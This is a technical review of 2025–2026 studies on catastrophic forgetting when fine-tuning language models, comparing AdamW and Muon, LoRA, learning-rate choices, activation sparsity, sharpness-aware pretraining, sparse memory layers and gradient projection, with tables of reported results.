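Two 2026 studies pretrained one model with AdamW or Adam and another with Muon, then fine-tuned each with both optimizers. In both studies, fine-tuning worked better with the optimizer used in pretraining. Liu and colleagues call this "optimizer-model consistency", and Qu and colleagues use "optimizer mismatch" for the harm from switching optimizers. Jingyuan Liu and colleagues had reported a similar pattern in 2025, in work on scaling Muon to larger models.

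### Frontiers for GPT-2-sized models

Fine-tuning a model at a higher learning rate usually teaches it more of the new task but destroys more of its old ability, so a single run per method is a poor basis for comparison. Liu and colleagues instead plotted learning-forgetting frontiers. They ran each method at several learning rates and saved checkpoints along the way. At each checkpoint, they measured forgetting by the loss on held-out web text and learning by the loss on held-out examples of the new task.

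The frontier consists of the checkpoints that no other checkpoint of the same method beats on both losses. Suppose three checkpoints have web-text and task losses of 3.05 and 0.50, 3.20 and 0.40, and 3.22 and 0.45. The first two are on the frontier, but the third is not, because the second has lower losses on both.

The fine-tuning tasks were MetaMathQA (mathematics problems with worked answers), Alpaca (instructions with responses) and Magicoder (programming). Each run lasted about two passes over the data. The MetaMathQA frontiers use about 80 checkpoints per optimizer, while the Alpaca frontiers use only about 20, so the Alpaca curves are coarser.

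On all three tasks, and for both pretrained models, fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer gave a better tradeoff between learning and forgetting than SGD did. Models fine-tuned with SGD learned the tasks reasonably well but forgot much more for the same amount of learning. One possible reason is that a plain gradient step on one token strongly disturbs every other token that shares an outlier dimension with it. If so, SGD should cause less forgetting in the Muon-pretrained model, which probably has weaker outliers.

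Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MetaMathQA, measuring benchmark accuracy instead of loss. Training all the weights with AdamW gave a better frontier than Muon or LoRA. Llama 2 was also pretrained with AdamW, and Liu and colleagues found no suitable open model of that size pretrained with Muon. The result at this scale could therefore reflect optimizer-model consistency, or AdamW could simply be the better fine-tuning optimizer.

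### The NanoChat models

Qu and colleagues used the NanoChat code to pretrain two models with 561 million weights each, one with Adam and one with Muon, on about 11 billion tokens of educational web text. They tuned Adam's learning rate so that the models had similar benchmark scores, 0.19 for Adam and 0.21 for Muon. They then fine-tuned both models on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, and reported the best perplexity from a sweep of learning rates, averaged over three random seeds. The table shows each result divided by that model's perplexity before fine-tuning, so lower is better.

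| Fine-tuning method | Muon-pretrained model | Adam-pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, all weights | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Adam, all weights | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| Muon with LoRA | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| Adam with LoRA | 0.733 | 0.721 |

When all the weights were trained, switching optimizers between pretraining and fine-tuning worsened the result by 0.023 for the Muon-pretrained model and 0.009 for the Adam-pretrained one. The choice of pretraining optimizer mattered more than whether fine-tuning used the same one. Before division, the Muon-pretrained model's worst perplexity was 14.84, slightly better than the Adam-pretrained model's best of 14.95.

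These scores measure how well the models learned WikiText-2, not how much they forgot. Qu and colleagues infer damage to pretrained knowledge from the learning rates. Each optimizer's best rate was lower on the model pretrained with the other optimizer, falling from 0.03 to 0.009 for Adam and from 0.9 to 0.5 for Muon. A model that tolerates only smaller steps may be losing something it needs, but this evidence is indirect. Also, 0.9 was the highest rate tested, so Muon might have done even better on the Muon-pretrained model at a higher rate.

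### Forgetting in Llama 2-7B

To test forgetting directly, Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on 100,000 MetaMathQA examples. They measured learning by its accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems and forgetting by its accuracy on five commonsense benchmarks. The row "Muon, more exact step" shows results with Polar Express, a procedure that brings the singular values of Muon's step closer to equal.

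| Method | Mathematics | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | not reported | 63.5% |
| Adam, all weights | 61.7% | 56.8% |
| Muon, all weights | 57.4% | 55.4% |
| Muon, more exact step, all weights | 57.9% | 54.1% |
| Adam with LoRA | 59.6% | 57.7% |
| Muon with LoRA | 59.6% | 56.9% |

Among the methods that trained all the weights, Adam learned more and forgot less. The more exact version of Muon forgot the most, as one would expect if the equal-sized steps themselves cause the forgetting.

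However, most of the forgetting occurred regardless of the optimizer. Average accuracy across five benchmarks fell by 6.7 points under Adam and 8.1 under Muon. About half of Adam's loss came from ARC-Easy, where accuracy fell from 73.8 to 56.7 percent. Muon scored 56.2 percent there, so the optimizer made little difference on the benchmark with the largest drop. Qu and colleagues also left out WinoGrande and BoolQ because scores on them rose after fine-tuning, so the five-benchmark average overstates the overall damage to commonsense ability.

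A simpler explanation for Muon's extra forgetting is that Muon moved the weights farther from their pretrained values. On mathematics, the l2 distance from the pretrained weights was 2.4 times as large for Muon as for Adam. On a commonsense task, where the two optimizers performed about equally well, Muon's distance was 0.8 times Adam's.

If the pretraining loss curved equally along both updates, forgetting would grow with the square of the distance the weights moved, and Muon would forget about 5.6 times as much as Adam. Muon's drop in accuracy was only 1.2 times as large. The comparison is rough because accuracy and loss are different measures, but it suggests that much of Muon's extra movement was in directions that mattered little to the old abilities. The extra movement did not help with the new task either, since Muon learned less.

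Without LoRA, Muon moved the weights farther than Adam and forgot more. With LoRA, Muon moved them only 0.83 times as far as Adam on mathematics but still forgot more, scoring 0.8 points lower on commonsense. Distance alone therefore doesn't explain the difference between the optimizers, although a gap of 0.8 points is small.

### The disagreement over LoRA

Liu and colleagues found that for any LoRA checkpoint, some checkpoint from full fine-tuning forgot less and learned at least as much. Qu and colleagues found that LoRA preserved old abilities better than full fine-tuning and recommended it for fine-tuning Adam-pretrained models with Muon.

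The 2024 paper *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Dan Biderman and colleagues, popularized the idea that LoRA protects old abilities. According to Liu and colleagues, that study compared each method at only one learning rate, the best one for the new task. Qu and colleagues also chose each method's learning rate by its score on the new task.

This choice can reverse the conclusion. Suppose full fine-tuning, at its best learning rate for the new task, reaches 62 percent on that task and keeps 57 percent on the old one. LoRA reaches 60 and keeps 58, so it has learned less and forgotten less. But suppose full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate reaches 61 and keeps 59. That run beats LoRA on both tasks, but a comparison of each method's best new-task score leaves it out.

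Liu and colleagues reproduced both outcomes with Llama-2-7B. When they kept only the learning rate with the best mathematics score for each method, LoRA learned less and forgot less. At smaller learning rates, full fine-tuning learned more and forgot less than LoRA. The two studies are therefore compatible, because LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning when the learning rate is chosen only for the new task, but a lower learning rate can achieve the same protection without LoRA. Liu and colleagues may have missed part of LoRA's frontier on the GPT-2-sized models, though, because the lowest learning rate they list for it was ten times the lowest for full fine-tuning.

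Liu and colleagues found that higher LoRA ranks generally gave better frontiers, while Qu and colleagues found that models trained with Adam and LoRA forgot more as the rank rose. Both findings can be true because Qu and colleagues held the learning rate fixed in that test. A higher rank can cause more forgetting at one learning rate and still allow a better compromise once the rate is adjusted.

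With Muon and LoRA, forgetting fell as the rank rose to between 32 and 64, where it nearly matched forgetting with Adam. At higher ranks, the model forgot faster than with Adam. This doesn't fit Qu and colleagues' simplified theory, in which the two optimizers make the same update at rank 1 and can differ more as the rank rises. They suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn the task without disturbing old knowledge.

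Qu and colleagues also found that LoRA narrowed the gap between Adam and Muon by an average of 0.72 percentage points across their language and vision tasks, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.41 to 1.04. Sometimes the gap narrowed without Muon improving. On the Adam-pretrained NanoChat model, it shrank from 0.009 to 0.002 because LoRA made Adam much worse and Muon slightly worse. On Llama 2-7B mathematics, Muon gained 2.2 points with LoRA and Adam lost 2.0.

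### Learning rates

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) studied the learning rate by itself. They fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights each on conversations with an assistant, using a range of learning rates, and tracked their scores on six tests of general ability. At the same fine-tuning loss, models trained at higher learning rates scored lower on these tests.

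The experiments also measured how far fine-tuning rotated the main directions of the residual stream's activations. At the same fine-tuning loss, higher learning rates caused more rotation. Over a single step, the rotation grew in proportion to the step size, but the improvement in loss grew more slowly.

For example, suppose a step of size α rotates the activations by α units and lowers the loss by α − α²/2. Eight steps of size 0.2 and three steps of size 0.8 both lower the loss by 1.44 in total, but the small steps rotate the activations by 1.6 units in total and the large steps by 2.4.

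*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from a bound for SGD, in which the forgetting from one step is limited by the learning rate times the square root of the current training loss. When the loss falls from 4 to 1, the learning rate can double without raising this limit, so the method starts with a small learning rate and increases it as the loss falls.

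This makes it hard to interpret comparisons that test each optimizer at only one learning rate. Learning rates also aren't equivalent across optimizers. On Llama 2-7B, Qu and colleagues' best rates for training all the weights on mathematics were 0.00001 for Adam and 0.00005 for Muon. Liu and colleagues' frontiers are therefore stronger evidence that matching optimizers reduces forgetting than Qu and colleagues' Llama accuracies.

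### Whether sparser models forget less

A model with sparser activations might forget less in general, or only when the fine-tuning updates suit those activations. Optimizer-model consistency is relevant to the second possibility. If the first is true, AdamW-pretrained models, whose activations are sparser, should have better frontiers when each model is fine-tuned with the optimizer used to pretrain it.

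Liu and colleagues made this comparison, and the results varied by task. Muon was clearly better on Alpaca, slightly better on Magicoder and slightly worse on MetaMathQA. Before any fine-tuning, the Muon-pretrained model already had a much lower loss on MetaMathQA, 3.200 compared with 3.510 for the AdamW-pretrained model. AdamW's gains during fine-tuning are therefore larger than the final frontiers suggest, but the sparser model was not consistently better.

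Li, Gai and colleagues ran the comparison on a much larger scale, with nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs. The models had 30 to 600 million weights and were trained on between 150 million and 154 billion tokens. Muon-pretrained models had better frontiers when there was little pretraining data, but AdamW-pretrained models had better frontiers when there was more, even though Muon always reached the lower pretraining loss.

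On StackMathQA, a set of mathematics questions and answers, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per weight for the smallest model and 10 for the largest. The total data at the crossover was similar, about 9.6 billion tokens for the smallest model and 6 billion for the largest. Liu and colleagues pretrained on 8 billion tokens, which may be why neither of their models was consistently better.

They measured activation sparsity after about 1 billion tokens, well before this crossover. AdamW's activations were already much sparser than Muon's at that point, but the results of Li, Gai and colleagues suggest that Muon's model would still have had the better frontier. Sparser activations therefore do not seem to guarantee less forgetting. A firmer test would measure ρ in the same models at every data budget and check whether it changes when the frontiers cross.

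Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, also found that Muon-pretrained language models performed better after fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues consider this consistent with their own results for small amounts of data.

### Other differences between the pretrained models

Neither study of optimizer mismatch varied activation sparsity on its own. Changing the pretraining optimizer changes many properties of a model at once, and any of them could explain the pattern. Qu and colleagues did not report activation sparsity, although NanoChat uses squared ReLU, which would have made inactive neurons easy to count.

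The stable rank of the weights was about 66 in Liu and colleagues' AdamW model and 115 in their Muon model, compared with about 192 for a 768 by 768 matrix of random Gaussian numbers. The weights of both trained models are thus concentrated in fewer directions than random weights are, and more so in the AdamW model. Qu and colleagues found the same difference in NanoChat's attention and MLP matrices throughout pretraining.

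The formula for forgetting leaves out the pretrained weights by assuming that the loss is equally sensitive to every output coordinate. But a later layer may amplify a disturbance tenfold in one direction and shrink it tenfold in another. A model whose weights have a few very strong directions could therefore be fragile along those directions and robust along others. The best fine-tuning optimizer would then depend on the spectrum of the weights, not on the sparsity of the activations.

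Ruan and colleagues found a related difference in the activations themselves. When they stacked the hidden states of many inputs into one matrix, the matrix's strength was spread over more directions with Muon than with Adam. Unlike ρ, this measure does not change when the coordinate axes rotate, so it captures a different property.

A model sits in a flat region if its pretraining loss rises slowly as its weights move from their pretrained values. For a small fine-tuning update Δ, forgetting is about ½‖Δ‖²κ, where κ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of Δ. An update of length 0.1 therefore raises the loss by about 0.01 if the curvature is 2 and by about 0.1 if it is 20.

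Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that looks for flat regions of the loss. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance to a point where the loss is higher, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 20 to 150 million weights with SAM and with AdamW, then fine-tuned them all with AdamW on five datasets.

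The SAM models had better frontiers than the AdamW models. With 60 million weights, pretraining on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuning on computer code, the loss on pretraining text rose by 0.1 for the SAM model and 0.5 for the AdamW model at the same fine-tuning loss. The SAM models also forgot less than AdamW models with the same pretraining loss, so the benefit doesn't come from the SAM models being at an earlier stage of training.

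Watts and colleagues then continued pretraining a billion-weight model, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, for 50 billion more tokens with either SAM or AdamW. The SAM version forgot 31 percent less after mathematics fine-tuning. It also lost 40 percent less when they stored its weights in 4 bits each, which saves memory but slightly changes every weight. This rounding involves no fine-tuning optimizer, so a match between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers cannot explain the benefit.

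The pretraining learning rate had a similar effect. Raising its peak or shortening its decay at the end of pretraining reduced forgetting, even when it made the pretraining loss worse. A decay over 20 percent of training gave the best pretraining loss, but the shortest decay Rofin and colleagues tried, 5 percent, gave the best frontier. They also attribute part of the forgetting after long pretraining to this decay, which increases the sharpness of the pretrained model.

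These results make it harder to tell whether sparsity affects forgetting. He, Noci and colleagues found that higher AdamW learning rates also strengthen outlier dimensions. Stronger outliers lower ρ, so a higher peak learning rate could make a model's activations look sparser and its loss flatter at the same time. Models with a lower ρ would then forget less, even if sparsity had no effect on forgetting.

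### Flatness and the number of active neurons

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, derived a direct relation between flatness and sparsity for MLP blocks with ReLU. It has the form

active neurons = flatness measure / (‖x‖₂² × g²),

where x is the input to the MLP block and g is the size of the loss gradient at a neuron's activation. A lower flatness measure means a flatter loss.

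A simplified calculation shows where this form comes from. The gradient of an active neuron's row in the up matrix is the neuron's activation gradient g times x, with squared length g²‖x‖₂², and the gradient of an inactive neuron's row is zero. With k active neurons and activation gradients of equal size, the squared gradient of the whole matrix is therefore k g²‖x‖₂². Near a well-fitted minimum, the average squared gradient is roughly the sum of the curvatures in all directions, a common measure of flatness. Dividing the squared gradient by g²‖x‖₂² gives k.

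Flatter models would therefore have fewer active neurons if the inputs and gradients stayed the same. But Peng and colleagues found that the denominator grew faster than the flatness measure during training. The neurons could become sparser without the loss becoming flatter, so a sparse MLP block is not proof of a flat minimum.

The relation is also about the number of active ReLU neurons, whereas Liu and colleagues measured ρ in SwiGLU models and at the inputs of every linear layer. Still, the relation makes it plausible that flatness affects both sparsity and forgetting. Peng and colleagues report that earlier work found sharpness-aware training makes ReLU networks sparser. If SAM models forget less and are also sparser, their sparsity may be a by-product of their flatness.

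Optimizer-model consistency is harder to explain by flatness. If one pretrained model were flatter than the other, it should forget less whichever optimizer fine-tuned it. But in Liu and colleagues' frontiers, the better fine-tuning optimizer depended on the model. Explaining that requires each model to be flat in the directions its pretraining optimizer tends to move, which is a stronger claim than overall flatness.

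### An experiment that would separate the causes

One could change the sparsity of a finished model's activations without changing its output by choosing a random rotation matrix R for each linear layer, then replacing the input x with Rx and the weights W with WRᵀ.

The rotation changes only the coordinates, preserving the singular values of W, the curvatures of the loss and the dot products between inputs. The inputs of an AdamW-pretrained model would therefore go from sparse to roughly Gaussian, with ρ of about 0.80. One would then keep R frozen, fine-tune the original and rotated versions with AdamW and Muon over a full range of learning rates, and compare the frontiers.

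Muon and SGD should give the same results on both versions, apart from rounding errors, because their steps rotate with the inputs, which would be a useful check on the code. AdamW's steps depend on the choice of coordinates, so its results could change. A second experiment would rotate only the ordinary coordinates and leave the outlier dimensions in place, to separate the effect of a few very large values from the effect of sparsity among the rest.

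| Reason AdamW suits the AdamW-pretrained model | AdamW's advantage after rotating all coordinates | AdamW's advantage after rotating only ordinary coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier dimensions | Shrinks | Remains |
| Sparsity among ordinary coordinates | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Weight spectrum or overall flatness | Remains | Remains |

The opposite test uses the Muon-pretrained model. Rotating its inputs so that the axes follow the directions in which they vary most would concentrate each vector in fewer coordinates and lower ρ. If AdamW works better with sparse inputs, fine-tuning with it should cause less forgetting in the rotated model than in the original.

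Testing flatness would require new pretraining runs with and without SAM for both optimizers. If flatness matters, SAM should reduce forgetting under every fine-tuning optimizer. If flatness also explains the mismatch, SAM should reduce the extra forgetting caused by switching optimizers. The rotation tests need much less compute because they can reuse existing pretrained models, and one of the Alpaca runs on a GPT-2-sized model takes only 800 training steps.

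## Experiments that impose sparse activations or sparse updates

The experiments below impose sparsity directly rather than through the optimizer. Researchers have penalized active neurons during training, built layers in which each token reads and updates only a few memory slots, and restricted updates to directions that earlier inputs do not use.

### Sparse neurons from the start of pretraining

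Cetin and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss equal to a constant times the average magnitude of all the neurons' activations. The table shows five versions of their 1.5-billion-weight model. The penalty constant was 0.00002 in the third and fourth rows and 0.0003 in the last. The third column gives the largest average ρ that the down-projection inputs could have, given the share of active neurons.

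| Model | Active neurons per token | Largest possible ρ | Loss | Average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swish, no penalty | 5,632 | 1 | 2.240 | 47.1% |
| ReLU, no penalty | 911 | 0.40 | 2.255 | 46.4% |
| ReLU, penalty from the start | 29 | 0.07 | 2.297 | 46.2% |
| The same, with dead neurons revived | 29 | 0.07 | 2.298 | 46.6% |
| ReLU, penalty phased in after 5,000 steps | 108 | 0.14 | 2.293 | 45.9% |

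With 29 active neurons per token, the model kept almost the same benchmark scores, so the knowledge these benchmarks test doesn't require many active neurons. The loss rose by 0.042, raising perplexity by about 4 percent. With an l1 penalty constant of 0.00003, average accuracy fell to 44.8 percent, although the paper's text describes essentially no drop at that strength. All five models were trained with AdamW, so any pressure AdamW puts on the l1 norm of the neurons must be weak compared with even a mild explicit penalty.

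One drawback of the penalty was that more than 30 percent of neurons died, meaning they did not activate for any of the million tokens in a training step. A dead neuron receives no gradient, so later training cannot store anything in it and must instead change neurons that other inputs use. Cetin and colleagues revived dead neurons by mixing a little random noise into their gate weights after every step. This almost eliminated dead neurons without raising the number of active ones.

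The last row suggests that a partly trained model is harder to make sparse. The penalty was fifteen times as strong as in the rows above, but the model ended with almost four times as many active neurons. An ordinary dense transformer might respond to a late penalty in the same way.

These benchmarks measure ability after pretraining, not forgetting after fine-tuning. Since the models with and without the penalty differ in little else, comparing their learning-forgetting frontiers would be a good test of whether sparse neurons reduce forgetting.

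### Sparsity outside the neurons

Imposing sparsity on the residual stream harms performance much more. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) kept only the 64 largest of 2,048 coordinates in the vector leaving each transformer layer, except in the last two layers. This limits ρ to 0.18. In a 24-layer model, perplexity rose from 9.33 to 11.63. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 64.1 to 32.6 percent, not far above the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that the rule does not materially harm performance.

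A model can also have sparse features and dense activation vectors. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the input of every MLP block from a few active features, chosen from a large fixed set. Most of the features are vectors whose coordinates are all 1/√d or −1/√d, so an input made of one such feature has ρ = 1. Their 1.3-billion-weight model needed 20 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.81, while an ordinary model reached 2.83 after 3 billion. Mack and colleagues estimate that training their model costs 8 to 14 times as much as training an ordinary model of similar ability.

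Sparsity can also remove a component of the activations that inputs need to share. In *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) set the smallest half of the input activations to zero in the trained Llama-3-8B model, and perplexity rose from 6.75 to 8.34. They then added a fixed vector, the same for every token, to the inputs of the sparse layers, which lowered perplexity to 7.83 and reversed about a third of the increase. Part of what the small activations had carried was therefore common to all inputs, so the model depends on some overlap between inputs even though overlap causes interference.

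### Sparse distributed memory

Evidence that sparse activations reduce forgetting comes mainly from small image networks. Pentti Kanerva's sparse distributed memory, a 1988 model of memory in the brain, gives each neuron a fixed address and a storage vector. To store a pattern, the model adds it to the storage vectors of the neurons with the nearest addresses. To recall it, the model adds up the storage vectors of the neurons with addresses near the query. Patterns with distant addresses use different neurons, so they hardly interfere.

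Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, turned this into a network with one hidden layer that learns by gradient descent. For each input, it keeps the k most active neurons and subtracts the next-largest activation from each of them. If k = 2, the activations (9, 7, 4, 1) become (5, 3, 0, 0). All weights are non-negative, and the network scales its inputs and each neuron's weights to an l2 norm of 1. It has no bias terms, which are constants added to a neuron's activation.

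The network learned to sort small photographs into ten classes, two classes at a time. It trained on each pair for 2,000 passes without seeing the earlier classes again. A network that can classify only the last pair scores 20 percent on all ten classes. With 10,000 neurons and k = 10, the sparse network scored 71 percent, compared with 21 percent for an ordinary ReLU network and 93 percent for a network trained on all the classes at once. Bricken and colleagues also tried penalizing changes to weights that had mattered for earlier classes. The penalty alone gave 65 percent, and combining it with the sparse network gave 86 percent.

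If each image activates 10 neurons out of 10,000 at random, two images share only 0.01 active neurons on average, so sparsity could prevent nearly all interference, but only if different classes use different neurons. The next table shows what happened when Bricken and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. Every version had 1,000 neurons and k = 10, so ρ was at most 0.10.

| Change to the sparse network | Final accuracy |
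|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| Negative weights allowed | 57% |
| SGD with momentum instead of plain SGD | 54% |
| Inactive neurons set to zero, nothing subtracted from the rest | 38% |
| k = 10 from the start, instead of lowering k gradually | 35% |
| Adam instead of SGD | 23% |
| RMSProp instead of SGD | 20% |
| Bias terms in the hidden layer | 20% |
| No scaling to an l2 norm of 1 | 20% |

Without the scaling, a few neurons with large weights were among the top 10 for almost every input. Training on each new pair of classes then changed those same neurons and overwrote what the network had learned about the previous pair. The activations were still sparse, but the classes no longer activated separate neurons. A shared outlier dimension in a transformer has the same effect.

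The optimizer results complicate the link between AdamW and stored knowledge. Adam keeps updating a neuron's weights after the neuron becomes inactive, because its running average still contains old gradients. RMSProp has no running average of gradients and doesn't update inactive neurons, but it did even worse. Like Adam, it divides each gradient by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. That average shrinks while a neuron is inactive, so the first updates after it becomes active again are too large. Bricken and colleagues think these large updates cause most of the damage. AdamW uses the same division, so an optimizer that produces sparse activations may still be bad at preserving what they store.

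Much of this does not carry over to transformers. The network's inputs came from a frozen image model, so they never changed, whereas the inputs to each MLP block in a transformer change throughout training. When Bricken and colleagues trained the image model and the sparse layer together, many neurons died and the network forgot earlier classes. A smaller k generally reduced forgetting, but it also lowered pretraining accuracy.

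### Memory layers with few updated slots

A memory layer replaces an MLP block with a large table of slots, each with a key and a value. The layer computes a query from the token's vector and compares it with the keys. It then picks the best matches and outputs a weighted average of their values. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, 2025) used a 1.3-billion-weight language model with one memory layer of a million slots. Each of the layer's four heads reads 32 slots per token. Lin and colleagues did not measure ρ, but it could be at most 0.006 for one head's list of weights over the slots.

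Their fine-tuning method freezes everything except the values of a few hundred slots, which it chooses again for each batch. The score of slot i is

(reads of slot i ÷ all reads in the batch) × log((N + 1) / (n_i + 1)),

where N is a number of batches of general web text, 1,000 in the experiments, and n_i is how many of them read slot i. For example, suppose one slot receives 5 percent of a batch's reads, but 900 of the web batches also read it. Its score is about 0.005. Another slot receives only 2 percent of the reads, but just 4 web batches read it, so it scores about 0.106. The method updates the second slot first because changing it is less likely to disturb other text.

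Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, with each batch made up of paraphrases of one fact. They measured forgetting by the drop in F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, on the factual questions in Natural Questions. F1 fell by 89 percent after full fine-tuning, 71 percent with LoRA and 11 percent with sparse memory fine-tuning, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other methods. Sparse memory fine-tuning also had the best trade-off between learning and forgetting when they varied the learning rate, the LoRA settings and the number of updated slots, so a poor choice of learning rate cannot easily explain the result.

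Sparse memory fine-tuning used SGD and the other methods used AdamW, but it still forgot less when every method used AdamW. Full fine-tuning with SGD could reach an F1 of 0.65 on the new facts, but its score on Natural Questions then fell from about 0.14 to 0.01.

Further tests on the same model help to separate sparse activations, sparse updates and low overlap:

- **Training all the weights.** Each token still read few slots, but the loss on mathematics problems ended at 3.87, compared with less than 1.5 for sparse memory fine-tuning. Sparse reading did not protect the model.
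- **Updating every slot that the batch read.** The model learned about as much as with the method's selected slots, but forgot more.
- **Updating the most-read slots, ignoring the web text.** This changed the same number of slots as the full method and, with enough slots, taught the facts about equally well. It still caused more forgetting.

The last test is the most informative because both versions made equally sparse updates to a model with equally sparse reads. They differed only in whether general text also used the updated slots, so low overlap accounts for the difference in forgetting.

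The slots also show roughly how such a layer stores a fact. The paraphrases of a fact and the question about it typically shared 100 to 500 slots. For the name of the cat in the British sitcom *Rising Damp*, they shared 169, but updating 25 slots per batch was enough for the model to answer correctly. Even in a very sparse memory, inputs about a fact access many more slots than the model needs to change to learn it.

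### Adding memory to a finished model

Lin and colleagues pretrained their model with a memory layer, which ordinary transformers lack. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced three MLP blocks in an already trained Qwen 2.5 model with half a billion weights with memory layers. They trained the new layers on general conversations to repair the damage from the replacement, then fine-tuned on factual questions. Full fine-tuning raised the loss on grade-school mathematics problems, while with sparse updates the model learned the new questions faster and generally forgot less.

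*Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares replacing the MLP blocks with sparse memory to keeping the blocks and adding the memory beside them. The researchers fine-tuned the same Qwen model on medical exam questions and measured forgetting by perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on trivia questions. The table shows the sparse memory version that did best on the medical questions among those without an extra trainable scale on the memory's output.

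| Method | Medical accuracy | Wikipedia perplexity | Trivia accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 34.4% | 13.15 | 25.6% |
| Memory replaces MLP blocks | 35.4% | 16.58 | 17.9% |
| Memory added beside MLP blocks | 36.9% | 12.72 | 25.2% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.47 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.91 | 16.3% |

Replacing the blocks did about as much damage as LoRA, even though the fine-tuning updates were sparse, probably because the old MLP blocks held knowledge that the short repair stage could not restore. Adding memory kept both measures of old ability close to their starting values, but the model learned only about half as much as with LoRA or full fine-tuning.

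Each method ran at only one learning rate, so this comparison has the same weakness as the early LoRA studies. LoRA might also forget little if its training stopped after a gain of 2.5 points. The experiment suggests that memory can protect an existing model, but it doesn't show that memory gives a better tradeoff between learning and forgetting than tuning the learning rate does.

Gupta and colleagues also used AdamW, which can undermine sparse updates. They set the gradients of unselected slots to zero, but AdamW can still move those weights through its running average of past gradients and through weight decay. Unless the code prevents this, the updates are less sparse than the gradients. Lin and colleagues had noticed that AdamW interacts with sparse updates in unexpected ways, and forgetting fell further when they switched to SGD.

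### Sparse updates in ordinary transformers

One can impose a sparse update on an ordinary transformer by fine-tuning all its weights and then undoing most of the changes. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025) tested this on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. Undoing the smallest 85 percent of the weight changes still left severe forgetting. The models forgot much less at the same sparsity when the rule for choosing which changes to undo took forgetting into account.

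This agrees with the results for memory slots. A sparse update can still do a lot of damage if it changes weights that old inputs depend on, and the largest changes may well be to those weights. The forgetting-aware rule did not make the model's activations sparser, since it acts only on the weight changes.

### Updates in directions that old inputs do not use

Sparse memory fine-tuning reduces overlap by choosing slots. Gradient projection, the approach of Saha, Garg and Roy, does it by choosing directions. Let the columns of U be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the old inputs to a linear layer. The method replaces the gradient G with

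G(I − UUᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix. Every row of the result is perpendicular to every old input x, so multiplying it by x gives zero.

Suppose the old input is (1, 1, 1, 1), which has ρ = 1, and the new input is (3, 1, 1, 1). Subtracting the part of the new input along the old one leaves (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5). Its dot product with the old input is zero, so a gradient step in this direction causes no forgetting. Its dot product with the new input is 3, compared with 12 for an ordinary step, so the model learns the new response a quarter as fast at the same learning rate. Neither the protection from forgetting nor the slower learning depends on how sparse the vectors are.

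The optimizer can undo this protection. SignSGD would turn the remaining vector into (1, −1, −1, −1), whose dot product with the old input is −2. AdamW can do the same because it also rescales each weight separately. Keeping the guarantee with these optimizers requires projecting the final weight change, not only the gradient. An exact Muon step changes the strengths of the gradient's directions but adds no new ones, so it would stay perpendicular to the old inputs.

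For language models, a bigger difficulty is finding the old directions. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) describes the ideal as projecting each new gradient away from the gradients of all earlier data. People who fine-tune a downloaded model rarely have its pretraining data, so they need to estimate those gradients. Even with the data, trillions of varied tokens would leave almost no direction completely unused, so in practice a method can protect only the main directions. The experiments of Merullo and colleagues suggest that the weaker directions, which remain open to change, may hold memorized passages and some facts.

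One language-model experiment found a small benefit. *Brainstacks* (2026) trained TinyLlama, a small open model, on four subjects in turn. Each subject got its own LoRA-type modules, which were then frozen. The projection kept new modules from learning in directions that the frozen ones already used. The table shows the loss on held-out text from chat, one of the earlier subjects.

| After training on | Chat loss without projection | Chat loss with projection |
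|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.507 | 1.477 |
| Mathematics | 1.839 | 1.778 |

Between these two stages, the chat loss rose by 0.332 without projection and 0.301 with it, so projection prevented only about 9 percent of the additional forgetting. It did not slow learning of the new subject, mathematics, where the loss was 12.1 percent lower with projection. The limited protection makes sense because projection covers only the directions used by the earlier modules, not everything the original model learned in pretraining. *Brainstacks* therefore adds a router that switches off modules irrelevant to the current text. This reduces interference by keeping updates from acting on unrelated inputs, but it does not make the activations or the weight changes sparse.
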